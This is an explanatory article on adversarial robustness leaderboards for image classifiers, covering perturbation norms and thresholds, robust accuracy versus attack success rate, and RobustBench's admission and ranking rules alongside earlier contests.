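# Adversarial robustness leaderboards for image classifiers: distance thresholds and the ranking of defended models

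## What does a robustness leaderboard measure?

A robustness leaderboard is a public table that ranks image classifiers by how often they still give the right label after an attacker has slightly altered the image to make them fail. The attacker works under a fixed limit, such as changing no colour value by more than 8 steps out of 255. The score is the share of test images that stay correct under every permitted change the testers could find. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up one such table, *RobustBench*, because more than 3,000 papers on the subject had left it unclear which defences work. In April 2026, its main table listed an ordinary undefended network at 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack, and the top entry at 93.68% and 73.71%.

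### Images, labels and small changes

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers divide these values by 255 to put them between 0 and 1, which is where fractions such as 8/255 come from.

Most of the rankings use one of three collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 pictures in ten classes such as cat, ship and frog, with 10,000 of them reserved for testing. Each picture is only 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of pictures but 100 classes, so each class has a tenth as many training pictures. It is much harder. According to RobustBench, one training recipe that reaches 70.69% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 reaches 42.66% on CIFAR-100. ImageNet, in its usual form, has 1,000 classes and more than a million training photographs. Networks commonly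 take these at 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 values, and both training and attacking the networks take far more computation.

A classifier turns the list of values into one score per class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) calls these raw scores logits. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1, so logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.5 for dog and 0 for frog become 57%, 35% and 8%. The predicted label is the class with the largest number, however small its lead.

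An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, though its true label stays the same. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and found that deliberate changes reduce accuracy far more than random noise does. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half were still classified correctly. Deliberate changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The original and altered images can look identical to a person, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from this observation.

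### How a gradient leads to an adversarial example

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traced the effect to the number of values in an image. In the picture above, cat leads dog by 0.5. If that lead were a weighted sum of the 3,072 values, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, moving every value by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the lead would reduce it by only 0.0003 per value but by 0.96 in total, and the label would flip to dog. If the directions were random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the lead would typically shift by about 0.02.

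Changing each of n values with average weight m by ε moves the score by ε·m·n. The shift in the score grows with the number of values, even though no single value moves by more than ε. In the example, a change of about 4.2/255 per value would have been enough to close the gap, which is the picture's smallest adversarial distance.

Real networks are not linear, but over short distances a gradient plays the part of the weights. Training relies on a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image states, for each of the 3,072 values, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. In training, one changes the network to lower the loss; an attacker leaves the network alone and changes the image to raise it. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in one step, the fast gradient sign method:

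x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L)

A change too small to see made GoogLeNet, a well-known network of the time, label an ImageNet photograph differently. With a much larger ε of 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of altered images of handwritten digits.

Taking one long step assumes that the gradient stays the same along the way, but it changes. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues therefore used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. If a step moves the image outside the limit, PGD projects it back to the nearest permitted point. The attacker can also repeat the process from several random starting points and keep the result that is worst for the model.

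### Measuring the size of a change

A limit on "slight" changes requires a way to measure them, and the leaderboards use norms. Write δ for the perturbation, the list of differences between the altered and the original image. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length √(Σδᵢ²), the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the changes regardless of sign, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of values that changed at all. Here are three perturbations of a grey image with four pixels, whose values are 100, 150, 200 and 50:

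| Change to the four values | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3, −4, 0, 0 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| +4, +4, +4, +4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| +12, 0, 0, 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 |

For the top row, √(9 + 16) = 5 and 3 + 4 = 7. On the scale from 0 to 1 one divides the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 figures by 255, while ℓ0 stays a count. (Carlini and Wagner count pixels rather than values, so that a colour pixel counts once even if its red, green and blue all change.)

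The largest of the three changes depends on the norm. Altering one pixel by 12 is the largest under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 but the smallest under ℓ0. The differences between norms grow with the size of the image. On a CIFAR-10 picture, moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, far beyond the 0.5 that RobustBench allows in its ℓ2 table. Yet an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 lets an attacker move a single value by 127 steps, which an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 forbids, so neither limit is stricter in every case. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance matches human perception perfectly, and they decline to say which is best.

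### From a threshold to a score

A leaderboard's rules include more than a norm and a limit. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and they argue that nobody could falsify a claim of robustness without one. An attacker with no limits could always replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. In the RobustBench tables for ℓ∞ and ℓ2, the attacker aims for any wrong label and has full knowledge of the model, including its weights and gradients. This is a white-box attack; in a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Carlini and colleagues defend the assumption of full knowledge with an old rule of cryptography, that security should not depend on keeping the method secret.

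The attacker can make any perturbation whose norm is at most a threshold ε, also called the perturbation budget. Croce and colleagues use an ℓ∞ threshold of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ImageNet.

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. With N test images xᵢ, true labels yᵢ and C(x) for the label that the model predicts:

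robust accuracy at ε = (1/N) × number of images i for which C(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The allowed perturbations include δ = 0, which leaves the image unchanged. An image that the model gets wrong without any attack therefore counts as a failure, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the model gets right.

There is an equivalent way to put this, and it makes the role of the threshold easier to see. Give each image its smallest adversarial distance, with 0 for an image that the model already misclassifies. Robust accuracy at ε is then the share of images whose distance is greater than ε. Suppose that five images have these distances:

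| Smallest adversarial distance, in 1/255 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result at 4/255 | wrong already | fails | survives | survives | survives |
| Result at 8/255 | wrong already | fails | fails | survives | survives |

The model classifies four of the five images correctly without an attack, so its clean accuracy is 80%. On the same images, its robust accuracy is 40% at a threshold of 8/255, where two are still classified correctly under attack, and 60% at 4/255, where three are.

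The attack success rate looks at the same outcome from the attacker's side. It is the share of initially correct images that the attack turns into errors, so the denominator is four, not five. At 8/255 the attacker breaks two of the four, a rate of 50%; at 4/255, one of the four, or 25%. The two measures are linked:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

At 8/255 this gives 80% × 50% = 40%, and at 4/255 it gives 80% × 75% = 60%.

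A threshold discards most of the information in the distances. At a threshold of 8/255, an image with a distance of 7.9/255 counts the same as one with a distance of 0.1/255. Carlini and colleagues mention the average smallest distance as another common measure. It needs no threshold and would be 6/255 here, but a few very robust images can offset many fragile ones.

### Why the true score stays unknown

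Those five distances were given. For a real network, they can't be observed directly, and trying every perturbation to find them is infeasible. Even if each of an image's 3,072 values can change only by a whole number from −8 to +8, the number of combinations has about 3,780 digits.

A better method uses the network's structure, but it is hard to apply to large networks. Most image networks consist of layers of units that compute a weighted sum and then apply the function ReLU, which passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into 0. If every ReLU is fixed as either active (passing its input on) or inactive (returning 0), the whole network becomes linear. Checking whether a wrong class can overtake the right one within an ℓ∞ threshold is then a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. But n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations of settings, a bottleneck that *Towards Proving the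 Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes. *Reluplex* (2017) presents an algorithm that avoids many of these cases by deducing a ReLU's setting from bounds on its input and guessing only where it must. The paper uses it to prove properties of aircraft-advisory networks with 300 ReLUs each, where a naive search would face some 10⁹⁰ cases. A typical leaderboard entry for CIFAR-10 computes more than a million ReLUs per image.

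A better algorithm might help with particular networks, but probably not with all of them. *Reluplex* claimed that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method keeps the running time manageable on every instance as instances grow, and that such a method would also solve many other famously hard problems. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) found and repaired flaws in the original proof. The repaired proof translates a logical formula into a network that can reach a specified output exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies the formula. The paper also showed that the problem is already hard for networks with one layer and one output. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. The problem becomes easy when their number is bounded, and with none it reduces to a single linear program, as *Verification of Neural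 Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes.

So in practice testers estimate robust accuracy from one side or the other. An attack that finds an adversarial example settles the matter for that image: the model is not robust there. An attack that finds nothing settles nothing, since a better one might succeed. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A proof works in the opposite direction. It establishes that no allowed perturbation of a given image causes an error, but where the proof fails the image may still be safe, so certified accuracy, the share of test images with such a proof, is a lower bound:

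certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The upper bound falls when attacks improve. A small demonstration included with RobustBench's software runs plain PGD on 50 images, 46 of which the model classifies correctly, and reports a robust accuracy of 58%. A stronger variant run on the same model breaks 19 of the 46, leaving 27 correct, or 54%. Even a very thorough search may miss the worst point. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This suggests that gradient methods seldom miss points with much higher loss, though they acknowledged that isolated ones could still exist.

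Both bounds are available for one entry in the April 2026 table. Its designers trained it to make proofs easy, and it has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%. The true value therefore lies within a range of 0.4 percentage points, but the model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. For models without such training, proofs usually give a much looser lower bound, so Croce and colleagues rank by the upper bound. Carlini and colleagues note that proofs cover only the images tested and guarantee nothing about any other image.

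### Training on the attack

Most of the defended models in these tables owe their robustness to adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples generated during training. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early form with the fast gradient sign method, weighting clean and altered images equally in the loss. Their network's error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. That drop was measured against a one-step attack, which Carlini and colleagues say nobody should use as the only test of a defence.

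Mądry and colleagues gave the method the form that most later work builds on. Write θ for the model's weights:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimisation outside is the training. Each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current model, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Every attack step requires another gradient computation, so training becomes several times slower. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, for the same reason as in testing.

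Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. RobustBench lists the model from their paper at 44.04%, with a clean accuracy of 87.14%. The undefended network in the same table reaches 94.78% on clean images, so robustness at this threshold reduced clean accuracy by more than seven points.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate can disagree

In an early RobustBench table, with entries up to November 2020, the model of Mądry and colleagues stands directly above one from a paper called *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*. By attack success rate the two would change places:

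| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 49.5% |
| *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy* | 80.89% | 43.48% | 46.2% |

The attack success rates follow from the other two columns; for Mądry and colleagues, (87.14 − 44.04) / 87.14 = 49.5%. Their model has a higher attack success rate than its neighbour but is still more accurate under attack, because it classified more images correctly beforehand. Out of 10,000 test images, it starts with 625 more correct answers than its neighbour, loses 569 more to the attack, and finishes 56 ahead.

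A more extreme case is the model with the near-complete proofs, at rank 92 of the April 2026 table. It gets more than half of all unattacked images wrong, but the attacks break only 27.0% of the images it gets right. For the models at ranks 8 and 10, whose robust accuracy is more than twice as high, the figures are 28.5% and 27.2%. Ranking by attack success rate alone would therefore put it above both. The rate is a useful measure of how likely an attacker is to spoil a correct answer, but it is a poor basis for a ranking because a model can improve its rate by misclassifying the most easily broken images even without an attack.

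Published attack success rates also depend on which images are in the denominator. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Attacks*, a page that collects benchmark results, defines the rate as 100 minus robust accuracy. It gives 29.3% for a 2023 model with a clean accuracy of 93.25%, but that figure includes images the model misclassified before the attack. Among the images it initially classified correctly, the rate is 24.2%.

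## How do public rankings admit, test and order defended models?

RobustBench accepts only certain kinds of classifier, runs the same four attacks on each, and ranks them by the lowest robust accuracy that any accepted evaluation has found. Earlier rankings used other rules, and several would have ordered the same models differently.

### Three admission rules

Some defences stop an attack from working without removing the adversarial examples, so they score high on a standard test until a tailored attack lowers the score. Croce and colleagues noticed that the same few designs were used in many of these cases, and excluded those designs from their ranking.

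The first rule is that a classifier must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input. A gradient of zero gives PGD and similar attacks no direction to follow. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so the gradient is zero and PGD never changes the image. Yet an attacker with a threshold of 8 steps can raise 100 to 108, which rounds to 112, so the network receives a change of 16, twice the threshold. An attacker can also estimate the gradient from the model's outputs, but such attacks perform worse than gradient-based ones. Another option is to replace the rounding with a smooth function when computing the gradient, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The right function depends on the defence, which makes the technique hard to standardise.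 Croce and colleagues knew of no competitive defence based solely on zero gradients, so the rule had little downside.

The forward pass, the computation that leads from image to label, must also be deterministic. Some defences add random noise or random transformations, so the same image can get different labels on different runs, and robust accuracy no longer has its usual meaning. If a randomised model labels an altered image correctly 90% of the time and the runs are independent, an attacker has a 10% chance of an error with one submission but a 65% chance of at least one error with ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Randomness also makes the gradients noisy. Testers usually average the gradient over many runs, which often works but is not always enough. Croce and colleagues concede that randomness can improve robustness and that some randomised methods come with proofs.

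Finally, the model must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Some defences run a small search for each image, such as for the closest picture that a generative model can produce, and then classify the result. To get a gradient, an attacker would have to work backwards through every step of that search, which is very difficult or takes an extremely large amount of computation. Testers usually have to combine hand-made losses instead, and these differ from one defence to the next.

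The maintainers restricted entries to keep the test reliable, and they acknowledge that this could discourage research on the excluded designs. They promised to lift the restrictions if reliable standard tests became available. In May 2026, their software page still listed all three restrictions.

### From submission to score

A designer submits a model to RobustBench by filling in a form on GitHub. A publicly available paper must describe the method, but it can be a preprint. The designer must also share the checkpoint, the file with the trained weights, though not necessarily with the public. The maintainers can temporarily list a model without a checkpoint if its designers have run AutoAttack themselves, but they mark the result as unverified and may later remove it.

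RobustBench supplies a function that measures clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack and writes both to a file. The model's designer fills in the rest by hand, including the robust accuracy reported in the paper. The example file on the software page, for a model from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, lists a reported robust accuracy of 58% and 53.42% under AutoAttack. A common test should catch overestimates like this one, which is almost five points.

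The maintainers then run AutoAttack independently of the designers. The suite has three white-box attacks and one black-box attack, and each runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail. Designers choose no settings, so they can't weaken the test by choosing badly. The suite can take a long time to run; one CIFAR-10 model took 11.8 hours on a single graphics processor.

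ImageNet needed extra rules. Testing on all 50,000 validation images would have been impractical, so Croce and colleagues drew 5,000 at random and use the same ones for every entry. Models can keep their own image resolution and cropping, which the maintainers treat as design choices like the architecture. They acknowledge that attackers therefore do not search quite the same space for every model. The maintainers also fixed the versions of two software libraries, because changing them moved a model's clean accuracy by up to 0.16 points, or 8 of the 5,000 images.

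AutoAttack also issues a warning when its black-box attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the white-box attacks achieved, which on CIFAR-10 means more than 20 of the 10,000 test images. An attacker who can read the weights should not do worse than one who cannot, so a gap like this suggests that the gradients are misleading. The maintainers introduced the warning because of a defence called k-winners-take-all. Its designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, with the black-box attack alone accounting for more than ten points of the drop. When the maintainers ran that attack with 30 restarts instead of one, the figure fell to 7.40%.

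Anyone who finds a lower robust accuracy with another attack can submit the result, whether or not the entry is flagged. These external evaluations can move an entry by many places or barely change its score. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table, an attack called MALT lowered the leader's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image.

### Which column sets the order

Each row lists the rank, the paper's title with any notes, the clean accuracy (headed "standard accuracy"), the robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the best-known robust accuracy, the warning flag, whether the model used extra training data, the architecture, and the place of publication. The table ranks models by best-known robust accuracy, which is the lowest value from AutoAttack or any accepted external evaluation.

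In the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ table of 2 April 2026, MeanSparse has the highest AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but ranks second because a later attack with BPDA reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. Stable Neural ODE lost more accuracy. Its AutoAttack score of 71.28% would put it fifth, but its lowest known accuracy under attack, 64.20%, puts it 16th.

RobustBench's table of late 2020 had only one column for robust accuracy, which gave the designers' own figure where that was lower than AutoAttack's. *Recent Releases of robustbench*, a page of release notes on the open-source software index ecosyste.ms, lists a change to "sort models including external evaluations" between versions 1.0 and 1.1. People who use the tables do not always rank models by the column the maintainers chose. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) used the AutoAttack scores and so named MeanSparse the most robust model on CIFAR-10.

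RobustBench's April table gives a best-known figure below the AutoAttack score for only 16 of its 99 rows, so the choice between the two makes no difference for most entries. In 12 of the 16, the lower figure comes from the designers' own evaluation and differs by at most 0.37 points. The gap is larger for the other four, ranging from 2.2 to 11.1 points for the two MeanSparse entries, Stable Neural ODE and k-winners-take-all. The remaining 83 rows are harder to interpret, because stronger attacks may not lower their scores or nobody may have submitted one.

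The flag cannot replace these evaluations. Only Stable Neural ODE and k-winners-take-all appear to have it, which leaves out both MeanSparse entries. The column reads "Unknown" for 32 rows, mostly older ones.

Some other details are easy to misread. The extra-data column does not count synthetic images, so the leading model has a cross there even though its designers trained it on an additional 300 million of them. Notes on seven entries give a threshold of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. The order of tied models means nothing. Stable Neural ODE and another model both have 64.20%, and the leaderboard and the software page list them in opposite orders.

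Clean accuracy does not directly affect the order. The fifth-place model has a clean accuracy of 93.25% and a robust accuracy of 70.69%, while the sixth-place model has a clean accuracy of 95.19% and a robust accuracy of 69.71%. Someone who expects few attacks might well prefer the sixth-place model. The table also offers little help in judging how much clean accuracy is lost in making a model robust, since it includes only one undefended network. Bunzel compared the defended entries with undefended models from other sources. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the defended models were on average 12.0 points less accurate on clean images than the best undefended model, and 7.6 points less accurate than undefended models of the same or a similar architecture.

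### Current standings

Three papers lead the four main tables. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) ranks first on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang et al., 2023) ranks first on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 and on CIFAR-100. *MIMIR* (Xu et al.) ranks first on ImageNet. The entry counts come from Bunzel (July 2026) and exclude undefended networks.

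| Dataset and norm | Threshold | Entries | Leader | Robust accuracy | Date of standings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 98 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 2 April 2026 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 20 | Wang and colleagues | 84.97% | 22 May 2026 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 38 | Wang and colleagues | 42.66% | 3 April 2026 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 30 | Xu and colleagues | 59.68% | 22 May 2026 |

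The leaders for CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 and for ImageNet come from RobustBench's Model Zoo, its collection of downloadable models. The Model Zoo lacks a few leaderboard entries, so a model outside it could rank higher.

The model that led the main table in late 2020, with 65.87%, was 13th in April 2026. But the tables have stopped receiving newer work. Bunzel found no model from after 2024 on either CIFAR-10 table, and the newest dated papers on the other two tables are also from 2024. In August 2025, ecosyste.ms listed the last change to RobustBench's code as 31 March 2025. A defence from 2025 or 2026 that nobody has submitted has no rank, however good it is, so first place now means first among methods published by 2024.

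### Earlier contests: one model, many attacks

The first well-known public tables ranked attacks, not defences. In 2017, Mądry's research group set up the *MNIST challenge*, on handwritten digits with an ℓ∞ threshold of 0.3, and the *CIFAR10 challenge*, with a threshold of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. For each, the organisers trained one network, kept its weights secret and asked others to attack it. They ranked attacks by the accuracy the network retained, with the lowest first. Later that year, they released both networks' weights and opened new tables for white-box attacks. The MNIST challenge took submissions until May 2022.

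This rule rewards any improvement in attacking one network, and it yields an ever tighter upper bound on that network's robustness. It cannot show whether another defence is better. The organisers hoped that designers of other defences would set up similar challenges, which would have made comparison possible. Instead, it became common to try new attacks on Mądry and colleagues' models and those of one other paper. Croce and colleagues suspect that some attacks have become overfitted to these models. On the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group, the best attack beat the second best by only 0.03 percentage points, or three images.

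A competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2017 ranked attacks and defences submitted by participants. The organisers ran every defence on the images produced by every attack, and a defence's score was the number of these images it classified correctly. This made many defences comparable for the first time, but only against the submitted attacks and only until a fixed deadline. Croce and colleagues cite the deadline as a reason for keeping RobustBench open-ended.

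### Averages over attacks

Adding up points has another drawback, which came up in a dispute over DEEPSEC, a platform on which Ling and colleagues tested many combinations of attacks and defences. Carlini published a critique of DEEPSEC in 2019. As Croce and colleagues summarise it, his first objection was that DEEPSEC reported average performance over several attacks instead of the worst case.

A made-up example with two defences and three attacks shows why this matters:

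| Accuracy under | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average | Worst single attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 90% | 90% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Defence B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Defence A has the higher average, but an attacker would use attack 3 and fool it on every image. Averages also depend on how many weak attacks the tester includes. Adding a fourth attack that leaves A at 90% and B at 80% raises the averages to 67.5% and 57.5%, although neither model has changed. Under a worst-case rule, another attack can only lower a score or leave it unchanged.

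Scoring a defence by its accuracy under the single most effective attack can overstate its robustness. If two attacks break different halves of the test set, the defence scores 50% against each, even though it is not robust on any image. RobustBench avoids this by counting an image as correct only if none of the attacks breaks it.

Carlini's other two objections concerned the threat model. DEEPSEC tested defences under threat models other than those used in their training, and it used excessively large perturbations. A model trained against small ℓ∞ changes may do badly against ℓ2 changes, but its designers never claimed it would resist them. If a perturbation is large enough to alter what a person sees, the model's new label may be correct. Croce and colleagues therefore gave each RobustBench table a threat model that matches the one used to train its entries.

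### Claims without a common test

On the RobustML website, designers state how robust their defences are, and other researchers try to refute those claims with their own attacks. An adaptive attack, one built for a particular defence, can be much stronger than any standard suite of attacks. A claim that survives several adaptive attacks therefore has real support.

RobustML ran no attacks itself, so readers could not tell whether an unrefuted claim had withstood attacks or had never been tested. A defence could therefore benefit from being obscure. Croce and colleagues call the site a valuable contribution but say that outside evaluations were too infrequent to give an up-to-date overview. RobustBench's standard run addresses this problem by subjecting each entry to at least one serious attack. That run lacks some of the strength of attacks tailored to a particular defence, so RobustBench,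 like RobustML, relies on volunteers to supply those.

A group at Tsinghua University did the testing itself. For *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, 2020), it ran several common attacks and searched for the smallest threshold at which each succeeded, which gives a curve of accuracy against distance instead of a single score. Croce and colleagues objected that the benchmark had only five defences on CIFAR-10, three under ℓ∞ and two under ℓ2, and left out some of the best defences and attacks. They also noted that it set no restrictions on the models it accepted, and that in a few cases it suggested more robustness than the defences' designers had reported, a sign that the attacks were too weak. A later competition on the group's software, ARES, went back to ranking attacks, though its first stage used 15 defended models instead of one.

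### Scores measured in distance

Other rankings did not use a fixed threshold. In the Adversarial Vision Challenge of 2018, attackers looked for the smallest perturbation of each test image that would fool a model, and the model's score was the median size of these perturbations. Attackers did not see the model's weights but could query it, so their attacks could adapt to the defence, unlike many of the attacks of 2017.

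Some of the rules on AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* were similar to RobustBench's later ones. Each model had to be deterministic and treat every image independently of earlier ones. It had 40 milliseconds per image, which left little time for an optimisation loop. Refusing to classify a legitimate image counted as an error, so a defence could not rely on rejecting images. Attackers could make at most 1,000 queries per image. This limit kept the contest manageable, but some true distances were probably smaller than those the attackers found.

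Distances can also be averaged, and the choice between a median, an average and a threshold can decide who wins. Here are three invented models with the smallest adversarial distances for the same five images, in units of 1/255:

| Model | Distances | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Median distance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 | **40%** | 6 | 6 |
| Q | 0, 0, 7, 7, 7 | 0% | **7** | 4.2 |
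| R | 0, 1, 2, 3, 40 | 20% | 2 | **9.2** |

Each model ranks first under one rule. P ranks first at the fixed threshold because two of its images lie beyond 8/255. Q has no image beyond that distance, but it has the highest median. R is fragile on four of its five images and has the highest mean only because the fifth is far more robust. The median is closely related to robust accuracy because it is the distance at which about half of the images have failed. To raise the median, a designer has to improve robustness on the images near the middle, whereas a better score at 8/255 requires moving more images past that threshold.

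Chen and Gu's RayS leaderboard reported robust accuracy at 0.031 and the average distance to the decision boundary, the point at which the label changes. RayS is a hard-label attack, which uses only the predicted class and not the scores behind it, so it works on models whose gradients are useless. It was among the best attacks of its kind, but with so little information it misses adversarial examples that a white-box attack would find. Croce and colleagues note that the leaderboard's robust accuracies tended to be even higher than those in the original papers, and its instructions refer readers to AutoAttack for the best current estimates.

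RoBIC, a 2021 benchmark, also scores models by distance, using a measure called half-distortion. This measure is meant to capture robustness independently of clean accuracy. An ordinary median or average distance depends on clean accuracy because images misclassified without an attack count as zeros and lower the score.

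## Why these thresholds, and does an image keep its label within them?

RobustBench scores each answer against the image's label from before the attack. This is fair only if no allowed perturbation changes what the picture shows, such as turning a horse into a dog. Croce and colleagues state that their thresholds are meant to meet this condition. They took the values from earlier work, calling them "thresholds ε established in the literature", and the reasons behind those values vary in quality.

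### Where the values come from

Goodfellow and colleagues based their argument on the precision of the data. An image stored with 8 bits per value discards everything smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to smaller changes. The ε of 0.007 in their ImageNet example corresponds to the smallest bit of the image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. This argument gives a definite threshold, but one too small to justify 4/255 or 8/255.

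They had a different reason for their threshold on MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits used in the MNIST challenge. Its pixels are nearly all either ink or background, so a classifier should cope with changes of up to 0.25, and people can easily read the altered digits. The challenge's threshold of 0.3 is slightly larger but still keeps ink distinct from background, because a pixel at 1 can fall only to 0.7 and a pixel at 0 can rise only to 0.3. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every digit into the same uniform grey.

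The two public challenges helped make 0.3 and 8/255 the standard ℓ∞ values for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues wanted the allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity, and left better notions of similarity to future research. Carlini and Wagner describe the ε of the fast gradient sign method as small enough to be undetectable. Both are reasons for a small threshold, but neither is a reason to choose 8/255 over 6/255 or 10/255.

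Early tests on ImageNet used a wide range of ε values. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites one-step attacks with ε from 2/255 to 32/255, which gave error rates of about 63% to 69%. RobustBench's threshold of 4/255 is near the lower end of this range. Croce and colleagues justify that threshold, and the ℓ2 threshold of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, only by citing the literature, so both are best treated as conventions. The common ℓ2 threshold of 3.0 for ImageNet is also best treated as a convention, and Croce and colleagues set no ℓ2 threshold for that dataset.

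### What each threshold lets an attacker do

An ℓ∞ threshold of ε lets the attacker move all n values by ε at once, which gives an ℓ2 length of ε√n. An ℓ2 threshold of ε, if the attacker spreads it evenly, moves each value by only ε/√n. For the usual thresholds, this gives:

| Threshold | Number of values | Greatest ℓ2 length | Greatest change to one value | Change per value if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
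| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 3,072 | 0.5 | 127/255 | 2.3/255 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 150,528 | 6.1 | 4/255 | 4/255 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 3.0 | 150,528 | 3.0 | the whole range | 2.0/255 |

With an ℓ2 threshold of 0.5, an attacker can change only 254 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image (about 8%) by 8/255 each, whereas an ℓ∞ threshold of 8/255 lets all of them change by that much. An attacker can also concentrate the change in a few values. The ImageNet ℓ2 threshold of 3.0 allows nine values to switch from one end of the range to the other, since √9 = 3.

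Robustness under one of these thresholds therefore guarantees little under the other. On CIFAR-10, a model that resists every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 is guaranteed to resist ℓ2 changes only up to 8/255, about one-sixteenth of the 0.5 threshold. A model that resists every ℓ2 change of up to 0.5 is guaranteed to resist ℓ∞ changes only up to about 2.3/255.

Scores also can't be compared across the two tables. Wang and colleagues' models score about 14 points higher on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞. A larger ℓ2 threshold would narrow or reverse this gap, so it doesn't show that ℓ2 attacks are easier to resist.

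Image size also affects how much change a threshold allows. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so even with the ℓ∞ threshold halved to 4/255, the largest allowed change has 3.5 times the ℓ2 length. The ℓ2 thresholds for the two datasets both allow a change of about two steps per value when it is spread evenly.

### Distances between classes

One way to test whether labels survive is to measure how far apart images of different classes are. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched four collections for each image's nearest neighbour with a different label. These are the smallest ℓ∞ distances they found, next to the thresholds they regarded as typical:

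| Collection | Between a test and a training image | Between two training images | Typical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The collections also contained a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy pictures, which Yang and colleagues set aside. In SVHN these were three images out of 73,257. (Their thresholds for MNIST and ImageNet are about a third of those in the MNIST challenge and on RobustBench, so the conventions are not uniform either.)

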